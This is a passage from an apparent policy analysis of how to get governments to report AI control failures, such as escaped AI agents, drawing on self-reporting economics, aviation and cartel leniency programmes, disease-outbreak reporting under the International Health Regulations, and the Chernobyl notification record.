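The best-known economic argument for a compromise is in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). The paper models people who might do something harmful and then decide whether to confess to the authorities. If they stay silent, the authorities catch them with probability p and impose a penalty s, so their expected penalty is ps. If they confess, they receive a smaller penalty r for certain.

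People who care only about the average penalty will confess as long as r is no greater than ps. Kaplow and Shavell's main point is that the authorities can set r equal to ps, or just below it. Everyone who does harm then confesses, but the average penalty is no lower than before, so people have as much reason to avoid doing harm. The authorities also save money because they no longer have to investigate those who confess. The argument also covers accidents, such as a chemical leak at a factory that can reduce the risk of leaks but cannot eliminate it.

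In the starting case, a government that hides an escape faces an expected penalty of 25 units, half the 50 it would face if caught. Other states could lower the penalty for reporting an escape to 25 and keep the penalty for being caught hiding one at 50. A government that reports would then receive 15 units less than the ordinary penalty for failure, but its penalty would be no lower than the expected penalty for hiding the escape.

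The table applies this charge to the containment example. The last two columns give the neighbours' average yearly loss before any compensation.

| Response to an escape | Reports? | Buys containment? | Loss if a warning cuts damage to 20 | Loss if a warning cuts damage to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for the escape, plus 10 if hidden | No | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing if reported, 50 if found hidden | Yes | No | 4 | 12 |
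| 25 if reported, 50 if found hidden | Yes | Yes | 2 | 6 |

Punishing only concealment, as in the second row, gets the government to report but makes it less careful. Under the 25-unit charge, the government reports and also maintains containment. Foreign help slightly weakens the incentive to take care, because it reduces the government's total loss from an escape from 40 units to 30. The neighbours could offset this by raising the charge. Since the help is worth 10 units, the government would still report at any charge below 35.

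The right charge is much lower when accidents are easy to hide. If the chance of discovery is only 10 percent, the charge is 5. A government that could hide its accidents so easily never expected to lose more than that, though victims might find the sum insulting. Punishing only concealment would then weaken deterrence by 5 units, and it would spare governments an argument over the size of the charge. If better monitoring raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent, other states could charge 40 and still receive reports.

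Kaplow and Shavell also say that someone who confesses when the police have little evidence should get a larger discount than someone who confesses when the police are close to catching them. The same rule would give a reckless state less reason to wait until it was about to be caught. If the ministry calls on the first evening, when the chance of discovery is 50 percent, it pays 25. If it waits until the neighbours start finding strange programs on their servers and the chance is 80 percent, it pays 40.

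The weak point is that other states don't know how likely a government thinks it is to be caught. If the penalty for concealment is 50, three governments that put the chance at 20, 50 and 80 percent expect penalties of 10, 25 and 40 if they stay silent. With a charge of 25 for reporting, the first still hides its accident, even though it would gain 10 units of help by reporting. The third reports but faces a charge much lower than the penalty it expected for silence, so it has less reason to take care. Cutting the charge to 10 would get all three to report but further weaken deterrence for the last two. Kaplow and Shavell likewise say that some people may keep quiet because they know detection is unlikely.

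Ministers may also weigh the risks differently from the people in the model. A cautious minister might accept a charge above 25 to avoid the risk of paying 50. A minister who expects to leave office before anyone discovers the accident may give the 50 almost no weight.

A heavy penalty for concealment can also discourage governments from looking for accidents, because they can't be guilty of concealing an accident they don't know about. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, study the same problem in firms that avoid checking their own compliance for fear that regulators will use the results against them. They argue that the fine should depend partly on how hard the firm looked. For AI, a government that had required its laboratories to keep logs and search for escaped agents could face a smaller penalty for an accident it missed than a government that had required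 neither.

### The value of early clean-up

Kaplow and Shavell's main model leaves out the damage an early report can prevent, though they mention in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill may help limit its effects. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) includes clean-up in its model. Firms that report always clean up when it is worth doing, while firms that stay silent clean up only if caught.

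Suppose an early clean-up would save the neighbours 80 units. If they discover half of all concealed escapes in time, they lose an average of 40 units per concealed escape. They may discover some escapes too late to save the full 80 units, which would raise the average loss. The neighbours therefore have a reason to encourage reports even if reporting does not improve care.

In Innes's model, firms that don't report an accident have no reason to clean it up until they are caught, but an AI laboratory might try to remove its escaped agents quietly. It could succeed with copies on its own machines, but copies on foreign servers would be harder to remove, because the laboratory would have to break into the servers or persuade their owners to act without explaining why. The argument for early reporting therefore applies mainly to accidents that have already crossed a border.

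Innes also finds that self-reporting lets a government set stiffer penalties for those who stay silent at no extra cost, because if the threat works, everyone reports and the government never has to impose them. The government can then spend less on catching offenders. Between states, a severe threat would be less useful if governments doubted that anyone would carry it out.

### Evidence from pilots, cartels and polluters

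Programmes for people and firms show that leniency can bring in reports, but most of the successful ones keep some penalties too.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots and airlines. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim attribute much of the system's success to these protections, to NASA's lack of power over airlines, and to early consultation with the industry.

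A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, but the immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or actual accidents. The two million reports show that people use the system, but not how many they would have filed without immunity. Promises of confidentiality evidently don't work everywhere, since a similar programme for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those later left.

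Denmark is a clearer comparison because it changed its law. Danish air traffic controllers had been reluctant to report mistakes for fear of punishment and publicity. In 2001 the country made their reports confidential and protected controllers who reported within 72 hours, except in cases such as sabotage or drunkenness. It also made it an offence not to report mistakes. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international working group on aviation safety, reports to the Danish air traffic service rose from 15 in the year before the new system to 980 in its first year.

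Most of the new reports concerned minor events, but reports of aircraft coming too close together, a more serious matter, also rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. That increase is hard to explain by a sudden decline in flying standards. But Denmark introduced confidentiality, immunity and a penalty for failing to report at the same time, so the figures are better evidence for the compromise as a whole than for leniency alone.

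Cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices, are closer to a government hiding an accident because their members know they risk heavy penalties. In 1993 the US Department of Justice promised automatic immunity from prosecution to the first member to report a cartel before an investigation had begun. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examined twenty years of American cartel cases. Discoveries rose just after the change and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the policy first exposed cartels and then discouraged new ones. The evidence is indirect, since nobody can count the cartels that remain secret.

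A company that wins immunity usually still has to compensate its customers, so the policy separates payment to victims from punishment, as a safe harbour for states could. But the policy depends on each cartel member knowing that another may confess first and leave it to face prosecution. A government that has lost control of an AI system usually has no accomplice who might confess, though a foreign company or a victim state might expose it.

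The results for pollution are less encouraging. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has cut fines for firms that find, promptly report and correct their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico) compared the violations that firms disclosed with those that the agency found itself, and concluded that firms mostly disclosed minor ones. Plants were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken them to court. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) found that hazardous-waste sites that reported violations were rewarded with lighter enforcement later. Leniency seems to have worked best when firms faced a real risk of being caught, and even then they disclosed fewer serious violations than minor ones.

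Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible. The two aims call for different designs, because people won't confide in an agency that may fine them. The industries more often use separate systems, with mandatory reports to a regulator for serious harm and voluntary, protected reports for near misses. States might do the same, since other countries can learn from a near miss at a laboratory even though it gives them little reason to claim compensation.

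### No court that can bind both sides

All these programmes operate inside one country, where a company can dispute a penalty in a court whose decision binds both sides. California can sue OpenAI over the harm it says the company's agents threatened, and OpenAI must answer. A country harmed by another country's AI system usually cannot force that country into court.

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, either in advance or for that case. Neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. Even if the prevention articles became a treaty, states would only have to consider in good faith the recommendations of a fact-finding commission, which either side could demand if they had not agreed within six months on how to settle the dispute. Even after a binding judgment, compensation may come very late. Albania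 did not settle what it owed for the Corfu Channel mines until the 1990s.

Without a court, nobody has the authority to set the 25-unit charge or to decide whether a government hid an accident or failed to notice it. The victim would decide in its own case, and the accused government would dispute the decision. Clear rules would only partly solve this. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited vague reporting rules by denying that faults were defects or affected safety, even though a regulator could investigate them.

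Nobody can make all the victims honour a discount either. Suppose one large trading partner imposes 30 of the 40 units of failure penalty. If the others reduce their 10 units in line with the 25-unit charge but the large partner refuses to reduce its share, the total charge is about 36. The ministry would report only if the charge were below 35, so it stays silent. A discount also wouldn't reduce the harm from network blocks or lost investment.

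Anonymity protects pilots who report mistakes, but it is of little use to a state in an emergency. A safety agency can study a pilot's mistake without knowing who made it, whereas neighbouring countries need to know where escaped AI agents came from and whom to call. An anonymous report might still work for a near miss that had not crossed a border.

The model also depends on a credible penalty for silence, which is much easier to impose on some states than on others. A small country that relies on imported chips has a great deal to lose. The United States or China could retaliate against anyone who tried to punish it, so its expected penalty for hiding an accident may be close to zero. A charge set at that level would also be close to zero, and the government would need another reason to report, such as the help it would receive or the risk that others would mistake its silence for an attack.

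## Whether governments report fewer outbreaks when reports are punished

Governments have much more experience reporting disease outbreaks than AI accidents. A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and visitors within days. If it says nothing, it may contain the disease before anyone abroad notices. Statistical studies suggest that some governments report less, or later, when reporting would harm them, especially if they can plausibly claim to have nothing to report. There is somewhat stronger evidence that offers of help encourage governments to report.

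Disease outbreaks are an imperfect comparison for AI control failures. Few people blame a government for the arrival of a virus, and most of the restrictions that follow are meant to protect rather than punish, though they still harm countries that report outbreaks.

### What the International Health Regulations require

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The present version dates from 2005 and took effect in June 2007. Before then, governments had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not have to report a new disease.

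A government now has 48 hours to assess a dangerous event once it learns of it. If the event may be an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Any case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza counts automatically. For other events, officials ask four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
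- Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. Because the last question is about restrictions, the same restrictions that tempt a government to keep quiet also strengthen its duty to report.

WHO can follow up news stories, messages from doctors and tips from other countries without waiting for a government to report an outbreak, and can protect a source's identity when there is good reason. It must then ask the government concerned to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. If the government won't cooperate and the danger justifies it, WHO may tell other countries what it knows. Countries that find imported cases should also inform WHO within 24 hours. A similar rule for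 AI would have the neighbours in the hypothetical case report the strange agents on their servers even if the ministry had said nothing.

WHO generally keeps a government's outbreak notification from other governments until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, or concluded that the disease is unlikely to be contained or that other countries need to act at once. This delay can give the reporting government time to get help before its trading partners react, unless the news gets out some other way.

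The Regulations also bar those partners from going further than WHO advises unless they have scientific grounds and no milder measure would protect them equally well. A country that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours (Health Policy Watch, *Omicron Travel Bans Violate International Health Rules*). WHO can ask the country to reconsider but cannot force it to.

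States pay no fine for breaking these rules, whether by reporting late or closing a border without good reason. Two states in dispute can ask WHO's Director-General to mediate, or go to arbitration if both agree. In terms of the reporting inequality, the Regulations raise the discovery probability and try to hold down the cost of reporting, but they set no concealment penalty.

### The 2025 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

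Amendments to the Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. They let WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest alert level for diseases that threaten to cross borders and strain health systems, according to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025). They also promote fairer access to vaccines, treatments and tests, and set up a committee of member states to support compliance without punishing anyone.

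The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, points out that the amendments give WHO no new powers and apply to most but not all of its members. The United States is among the countries that rejected them. The amendments did not add penalties for late reports or for excessive travel bans.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, could do more to reward openness. It depends on an unfinished annex under which countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. Indonesia once sought a similar exchange by asking for access to vaccines as a condition of sharing its bird flu samples.

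The agreement cannot take effect until countries settle the annex. An eighth round of talks in September 2026 achieved little, and the global health scholar Suerie Moon said that "the path forward is not obvious", according to NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). In November WHO's members recommitted to finishing the annex in time for their annual assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

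### Meningitis reports from 54 African countries

The most direct evidence on incentives comes from meningitis in Africa. Within ten years, one policy increased the drawbacks of reporting it and another increased the benefits.

In 1987 meningitis spread among pilgrims at the Hajj in Mecca. The next year Saudi Arabia began requiring all pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, more than many travellers from affected countries could afford. Officials did not enforce the rule strictly, but they reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries known to have the disease. A government that reported cases might therefore have made the journey harder for its pilgrims.

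After a large African epidemic in 1996, WHO set up a group to supply subsidised vaccine. To get it, a country had to report weekly case counts showing that the affected districts had passed a set threshold.

Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded which of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases to WHO each year. They then compared the yearly change in the share of countries reporting cases across three periods: 1980 to 1987, 1989 to 1995 under the Saudi rule, and 1997 to 2002 with the vaccine supply. As a check, they did the same for measles, which neither policy covered.

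The table gives the change in the yearly trend in percentage points, compared with the first period.

| Disease | Under the Saudi rule | With the vaccine supply |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Measles | −1.6 (may be chance) | −0.4 (may be chance) |
| Meningitis relative to measles | −3.4 (weak evidence) | +6.6 |

Under the Saudi rule, roughly two or three more countries (five percent of 54) stopped reporting each year than the earlier trend would suggest. With the vaccine supply, the trend improved by about three countries a year. When compared with measles reporting, the fall is smaller and less certain, but the rise remains. The study is therefore better evidence that help encourages reporting than that fear of restrictions discourages it.

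The countries that stopped reporting were mostly those that could do so without suspicion. Twenty-one of the 54 countries lie in the "meningitis belt", where epidemics are common. Before the Saudi rule, these 21 had reported on average more than four times as many cases as the others. If one of them had then reported none, Saudi officials would probably not have believed it. Reporting fell much less in the belt than outside it, and the total number of reported cases did not fall significantly, which suggests that countries mainly hid small outbreaks. The AI equivalent of a country outside the belt would be one with few known laboratories and no history of accidents.

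Reports could also have fallen because vaccination reduced the disease. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that vaccination should also have cut reports from the worst-affected countries, but those fell much less. More countries reported outbreaks when vaccine was later supplied, even though the vaccine should have reduced outbreaks.

WHO also introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis when the vaccine supply began, which may account for some of the rise. But the method should have made the most difference inside the meningitis belt, and the rise was larger outside it.

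Both policies also followed big epidemics. Meningitis epidemics in the region return every five to twelve years, so part of the fall in reports after 1987 may just reflect the end of one. That pattern can't easily explain why reports rose after 1996, when the end of another epidemic should have made them fall again.

The comparison by religion adds little evidence. The estimated fall was larger in countries where more than 1 percent of people are Muslim, as one would expect from a rule about the Hajj. But only six countries are in the other group, and the estimate for them is too imprecise to show a real difference between the groups.

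The data also contain only yearly totals, so the study can't measure how quickly governments reported. Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that this kind of study can't prove cause and effect.

### Late reports and unwilling governments

A government may report an outbreak late because it could not detect it sooner or because it did not want to admit it. Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, tested both explanations with data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found evidence that unwillingness causes delay, in addition to any lack of ability. Worsnop concludes that better surveillance may not be enough to speed up reporting, and that governments also need relief from the economic and political consequences of reporting.

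This supports the view that governments are less willing to report when they expect a report to harm them. But they may also delay for reasons other than fear of foreign trade barriers, such as an upcoming election or a wish to avoid panic at home. A promise from other countries not to restrict trade would help little in those cases.

*The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a January 2026 study of field epidemiologists, found a similar mixture of causes. Respondents described political, economic and bureaucratic obstacles below the national level, shortages of staff and tests, and trouble getting reports passed up to higher authorities. Other countries can influence a national government by changing how they respond to its reports, but they have little influence over a district health office.

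### Reporting speed since 2005

Countries have generally become faster at detecting and reporting outbreaks in recent decades, even though a report can still lead to travel bans. The 2005 International Health Regulations may have helped, but so may the internet and mobile phones, which spread over the same years.

*Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compares official WHO reports with ProMED-mail, an email service on which doctors and others share news of outbreaks. The official reports lagged ProMED-mail, but the gap narrowed as countries adopted the new Regulations. The size of the gap was also associated with civil liberties and human development. However, the gap had already shrunk sharply in 2003, the year of SARS, which may distort the result. The study also lacked data on communications technology, so improvements attributed to transparency may have come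 from better networks.

*Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links internet use and a free press to shorter delays in reporting outbreaks. That fits the idea that governments gain less from silence when others are likely to find out. But local doctors with internet access may also recognise and report diseases sooner, even if nobody wants to hide anything.

Research on reporting speed also tends to miss outbreaks that governments conceal successfully. The dataset behind *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* contains 347 outbreaks, 93 of them cholera, drawn from WHO announcements, so it would omit any outbreak that a government hid permanently. Average reporting delays could therefore shorten while some governments kept hiding outbreaks completely.

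### Peru, Surat and SARS

Individual outbreaks show how much a country can lose, but they are weaker evidence of whether those losses deter other governments from reporting. Peru's $790 million loss in 1991 did not stop its neighbours from reporting cholera when it reached them, and by the end of 1992 nearly every country in Latin America had reported it. Cholera on that scale is hard to hide, but a government can still avoid calling it cholera. Sudan and Ethiopia have at times used the term "acute watery diarrhoea" for outbreaks that outside experts believed to be cholera.

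In September 1994, pneumonic plague broke out in Surat, an industrial city in western India. About fifty people died and hundreds of thousands fled. Several Gulf states suspended flights to India, and some countries stopped importing Indian food. A common estimate puts India's losses in trade and tourism at about $1.7 billion. The government had little chance of keeping the outbreak secret with so many people leaving the city, so its openness is weak evidence of whether it would have reported an outbreak it could hide.

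The Regulations then in force covered both cholera and plague, but they failed to prevent bans that went beyond what the diseases justified. *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, a briefing note from Geneva's Graduate Institute, says the rules were revised because countries had complied unevenly during these two outbreaks and during Ebola in Zaire in 1995. The revision was meant to get affected countries to report more and other countries to impose fewer unwarranted restrictions.

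SARS is the clearest case of concealment among these outbreaks. On 11 February 2003 China's health ministry told WHO about 300 cases and five deaths, and it later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November 2002. Before the ministry's report, people in Guangdong were already sharing messages about a deadly illness by phone and online, and WHO had begun asking questions. Later that February an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and infected other travellers. SARS eventually reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people, and *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* cites estimates that it cost the world economy $30 billion to $100 billion.

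Officials kept concealing cases after the first report. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than officials had admitted. The government then raised its count for the city about tenfold and dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing.

Fear of foreign trade restrictions was only one possible motive for this secrecy. Chinese law treated information about new outbreaks as a state secret, the country was changing its leaders, and officials feared public alarm. The international rules of the time also did not cover new diseases, so China had no duty under them to report SARS. If other countries had promised lenient treatment, the ministry might have found it easier to disclose the outbreak, but local officials would still have had reasons to keep the news from their superiors.

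### Omicron in southern Africa

South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO on 24 November 2021, and its scientists announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would stop flights from South Africa and five nearby countries. On 26 November WHO named the variant Omicron, and the United States announced a ban on most travellers from eight countries in the region. Within about a week of the report, 56 countries had restricted travel.

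A survey of more than 600 South African tourism and hospitality businesses found that they had lost over $63 million in cancelled bookings since the announcement, according to Health Policy Watch. The businesses expected to lose 78 percent of their usual trade from December to March if the bans stayed in place. The head of Cape Town's tourism body estimated that the city was losing $15 million a day.

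These figures are early estimates from an industry that wanted the bans lifted. The four-month forecast also assumed that the restrictions would last, but Britain ended its ban in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month. Some tourists would have cancelled trips to South Africa for fear of the new variant even if every government had promised to keep its borders open. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, government decisions were only part of the reason travel collapsed, according to *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks*.

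Botswana's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Athaliah Molokomme, complained on behalf of 47 African states that the countries imposing bans had not followed the Regulations' procedure for justifying them. WHO praised South Africa and Botswana for reporting quickly and openly, but the praise did not bring the tourists back.

The bans also covered countries such as Malawi, where nobody had yet reported the variant, so not reporting it did not protect them. Countries that expect to share the consequences of a neighbour's report also have a reason to press that neighbour to delay it.

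South Africa, however, kept reporting new variants after it was punished, which suggests that punishment does not reliably silence governments. In December 2020 it reported the variant later named Beta, and Britain banned travel from the country within a week. Britain took South Africa off its list of restricted countries only the month before South Africa reported Omicron. In early 2022, South African scientists identified and announced two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5.

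South Africa's openness may owe a lot to how its science is organised. Its virologists work in universities as well as state laboratories, exchange data with colleagues abroad and talk freely to the press. A minister who wanted to hide a variant would have had to silence many people, and laboratories elsewhere would soon have found it anyway. A secretive government with a single military AI laboratory could silence its scientists much more easily.

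### Ebola in 2026

In this year's Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, slow detection could easily be mistaken for concealment. The government declared the outbreak on 15 May. The first patient investigators could identify, a health worker, had fallen ill in late April, and WHO had heard of an unknown and deadly illness on 5 May, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026). The local Red Cross described widespread fear over a series of deaths since 30 March. Genetic evidence suggests the virus was already spreading in February.

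The three-month delay may reflect missed diagnoses rather than government concealment. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention blamed the delay after the first known case on local health workers, who had not suspected Ebola. Doctors mistook several early infections for more common diseases such as malaria. Nuzzo (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, also attributes the delay to gaps in diagnosis. Scientists had known this type of Ebola for nearly twenty years and had tests for it, but the tests were not reaching the places that needed them.

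A penalty for late reporting could therefore punish a poor country for having too few laboratories. But weak surveillance can also be a choice. Malani and Laxminarayan argue that the prospect of sanctions can make a government less willing to pay for it.

Uganda confirmed its first case, a Congolese national who had sought treatment in Kampala, on the day Congo declared its outbreak. By 9 June Uganda had nineteen confirmed cases, and officials said fourteen were people who had come from Congo or their caregivers. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reported that the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and several other governments had already restricted travel from Uganda. Tedros, WHO's head, called the restrictions unnecessary and said Uganda was being open about its cases.

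Uganda also complained that global agencies had driven tourists away by grouping its outbreak with Congo's far larger one. Tedros said that WHO had since separated the figures. This kind of help takes almost no effort. In an AI incident, an international body could similarly specify which networks the agents had reached, so that other countries did not restrict a whole region.

The US government pressed European countries in June to tighten their own travel rules, according to ABC News' *US urges Europe to step up travel measures* (2026). A state that reports an outbreak may therefore face restrictions from governments that would have left their borders open without pressure from an ally.

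WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that Uganda had no new cases after 16 July and that the committee commended its rapid control of the disease. Uganda's outbreak was officially over in August, but American and Canadian restrictions were still in force in late October, according to The Independent Uganda's *Ebola or Politics?* (2026). When an opposition leader asked why, the government's chief whip cited continuing transmission across the border in Congo, allAfrica reported. A country may therefore remain under restrictions after its own outbreak ends because the disease is still spreading in a neighbouring country.

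Other countries still reported cases despite Uganda's experience. Kenya and Nigeria had both done so by November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Fear of restrictions evidently did not stop them. Both had a strong reason to seek help quickly, since almost half of the confirmed patients in Congo had died. An Ebola outbreak is also hard to hide for long once it spreads.

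### Restrictions that protect other countries

Some travel limits save lives, so a rule against all of them would be hard to defend. New Zealand kept COVID-19 almost entirely out for much of 2020 and 2021 by closing its border to most travellers and quarantining the rest. Uganda suspended direct flights and public transport across its border with Congo in 2026, while objecting to restrictions other countries had placed on Ugandans.

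The case for the Omicron bans was weaker. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November 2021, before South Africa reported it. A ban on travel from southern Africa alone could not keep out a virus that was already arriving from elsewhere. WHO said at the time that blanket bans would not stop the variant from spreading. A short ban may still have given some countries a little more time to prepare.

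Similarly, if escaped AI agents have already reached servers in twenty countries, blocking traffic from the country that reported them will do little good. A block might work if neighbouring countries imposed it while the agents were still on a few known machines, but this is also when the reporting country most needs to keep its own networks running.

Where restrictions are worth keeping, other countries could pay for some of the damage they do to the country that reported the outbreak. In October 2026 Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* proposed a fund that would quickly pay countries that report outbreaks. The payments would be fixed in advance so that countries would not have to wait for their losses to be assessed. Poorer countries would receive larger payments, and rich ones would not be eligible.

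The proposed fund would pay out when WHO declared an international emergency or a pandemic emergency. This rule is simple, but a government that reported early and stopped an outbreak before it became an emergency might receive nothing, even though its report had done the most good. Paying for the report itself would avoid this but risk paying for false alarms. The meningitis vaccine supply used a trigger between these two, because a country qualified once its weekly cases passed a threshold, long before the epidemic became a worldwide concern.

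### Whether reporting fell after Omicron

The meningitis study uses data up to 2002 and Worsnop's up to 2014, so neither can show whether the Omicron bans made governments report less. When Tedros warned in 2021 that such bans discourage countries from raising the alarm, he was describing incentives, not a measured fall in reporting. Think Global Health likewise argues that hiding an outbreak becomes "economically rational" when openness brings economic harm. This argument is plausible, but it does not establish that governments hid more outbreaks after 2021.

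The evidence from known cases is mixed. South Africa kept announcing variants, and Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria reported Ebola. But any outbreak that a government successfully hid because of the Omicron bans would not be among the known cases.

A better test would compare countries that lost a lot from the 2021 bans with similar countries that lost little, and measure how long each group took to share new variants before and after the bans. It would have to account for how much sequencing each country did, because many cut back sharply from 2022 onwards. Countries could have reported fewer variants because their laboratories had less money, even if ministers were no more afraid to report than before.

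## Whether an accident would come out anyway: the nuclear record

A government gains little by hiding an accident that its neighbours will discover within days. Fallout from a large nuclear accident can set off instruments a thousand kilometres away, but a smaller or more remote accident may leave no obvious sign abroad. The Soviet Union hid the Chernobyl accident from other governments for less than three days, but it did not admit an earlier explosion in the Urals for more than thirty years. An escaped AI system would probably leave traces in other countries too, but they would be harder than fallout to recognise and to link to a particular state.

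### Chernobyl

Early on 26 April 1986, an explosion during a safety test destroyed one of the four reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn the countries downwind. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. Forsmark's managers first suspected a leak at their own plant and sent most of the staff away. Then other Swedish monitoring stations found similar readings, and weather records showed that the wind had come from the Soviet Union.

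Swedish diplomats asked Soviet officials whether there had been an accident, but nobody would confirm one. At nine that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television announced in a few sentences that a reactor had been damaged and that the government had set up a commission. The announcement left out radiation levels and when the accident had happened.

The discovery probability in the reporting inequality was close to 1, so the Soviet Union had almost nothing to gain from silence. Near-certain discovery kept the silence short, but the government still waited to disclose the accident until Sweden had found the fallout. Bad information explains part of the delay, because the plant's managers told their superiors that the reactor was intact and passed on a radiation reading that was only the highest their instruments could show. But by the afternoon of 27 April the authorities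 knew enough to bus nearly 50,000 people out of the neighbouring town of Pripyat.

Secrecy did the most harm inside the Soviet Union, where many children kept drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. By 2015, doctors had recorded nearly 20,000 thyroid cancers among people from the worst-affected areas who were under 18 when the Chernobyl accident happened. The UN's scientific committee on radiation attributed about a quarter of these cancers to the accident. Warning Soviet families sooner would have prevented some of them, but notifying only foreign governments would not have.

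Outside the Soviet Union, the main harm from Soviet silence was delay. Iodine tablets protect the thyroid best when taken before exposure or very soon after. Poland learned of the fallout from its own instruments on 28 April and began giving iodine to more than ten million children the next day. If the Soviet government had warned Poland on 26 April, Poland could have started before the cloud arrived.

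### What other states did to the Soviet Union

Other countries mostly protected themselves. On 12 May the European Community suspended imports of fresh food from the Soviet Union and from six other eastern European countries that had not caused the accident. It exempted East Germany, which had special trade terms with West Germany. At the end of May the Community replaced the ban with limits on radioactive caesium of 370 becquerels per kilogram for milk and infant food and 600 for other food. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) Exporters could then sell any food that met the limits, but versions of these limits stayed in force for more than thirty years.

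The leaders of seven large Western economies, meeting in Tokyo on 5 May, publicly criticised the Soviet Union for failing to provide full and prompt information. This was a mild penalty for concealment. Some Western governments also offered help.

Farmers across Europe lost crops and livestock sales, and Britain and Sweden considered claiming compensation, but no government brought a claim. The Soviet Union had not joined the treaties on nuclear liability and did not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Lawyers also disagreed about whether a state had to pay for food that its neighbours had destroyed as a precaution. Governments with nuclear plants also had reason to hold back, since a successful claim would have set a precedent against them. Some governments, including West Germany's, compensated their farmers from public funds.

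The Soviet Union paid other countries almost nothing for the Chernobyl accident or for its silence about it, though it lost exports and was embarrassed. Its leaders may have expected worse, but there is little evidence that fear of foreign punishment kept them quiet. They were also slow to tell Soviet citizens, which suggests that secrecy was a habit.

### What the notification convention requires

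Governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. One of them, the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), deals with warnings. It took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

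Under Article 1, the duty to report begins when an accident releases radioactive material or is likely to, and the release has crossed a border or may cross one. The release must be large enough that it "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". A government must therefore report even if no one has been hurt, and sometimes before anything has leaked, whereas much of the law on AI incidents applies only after harm has occurred. The duty covers private companies under the state's jurisdiction as well as its own facilities, so it would bind both an operator and a home state.

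The article gives no figure for what counts as significant, and the state that had the accident makes the first judgement. Italy objected to this when it ratified the treaty and wanted governments to report every accident, including those with only domestic effects, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

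Article 2 requires the government to notify "forthwith" the states that the release may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear safety and inspects civil nuclear material. The government must also notify the IAEA itself. The first message covers what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. Under Article 4, the IAEA then informs its other members.

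Article 5 lists the details that must follow promptly:

- the facility involved and the known or assumed cause
- how the accident is likely to develop
- the amount and type of radioactive material, and how high it has risen
- the weather, radiation measurements and forecasts of where the material will go
- the protective steps the government has taken or plans to take outside the site.

The government need only send the information it already has and update it as it learns more, which makes it easier to report before the facts are clear. The government can also give details in confidence, which limits how the recipients may use them. Article 7 requires every party to name a contact point that can send and receive warnings at any hour.

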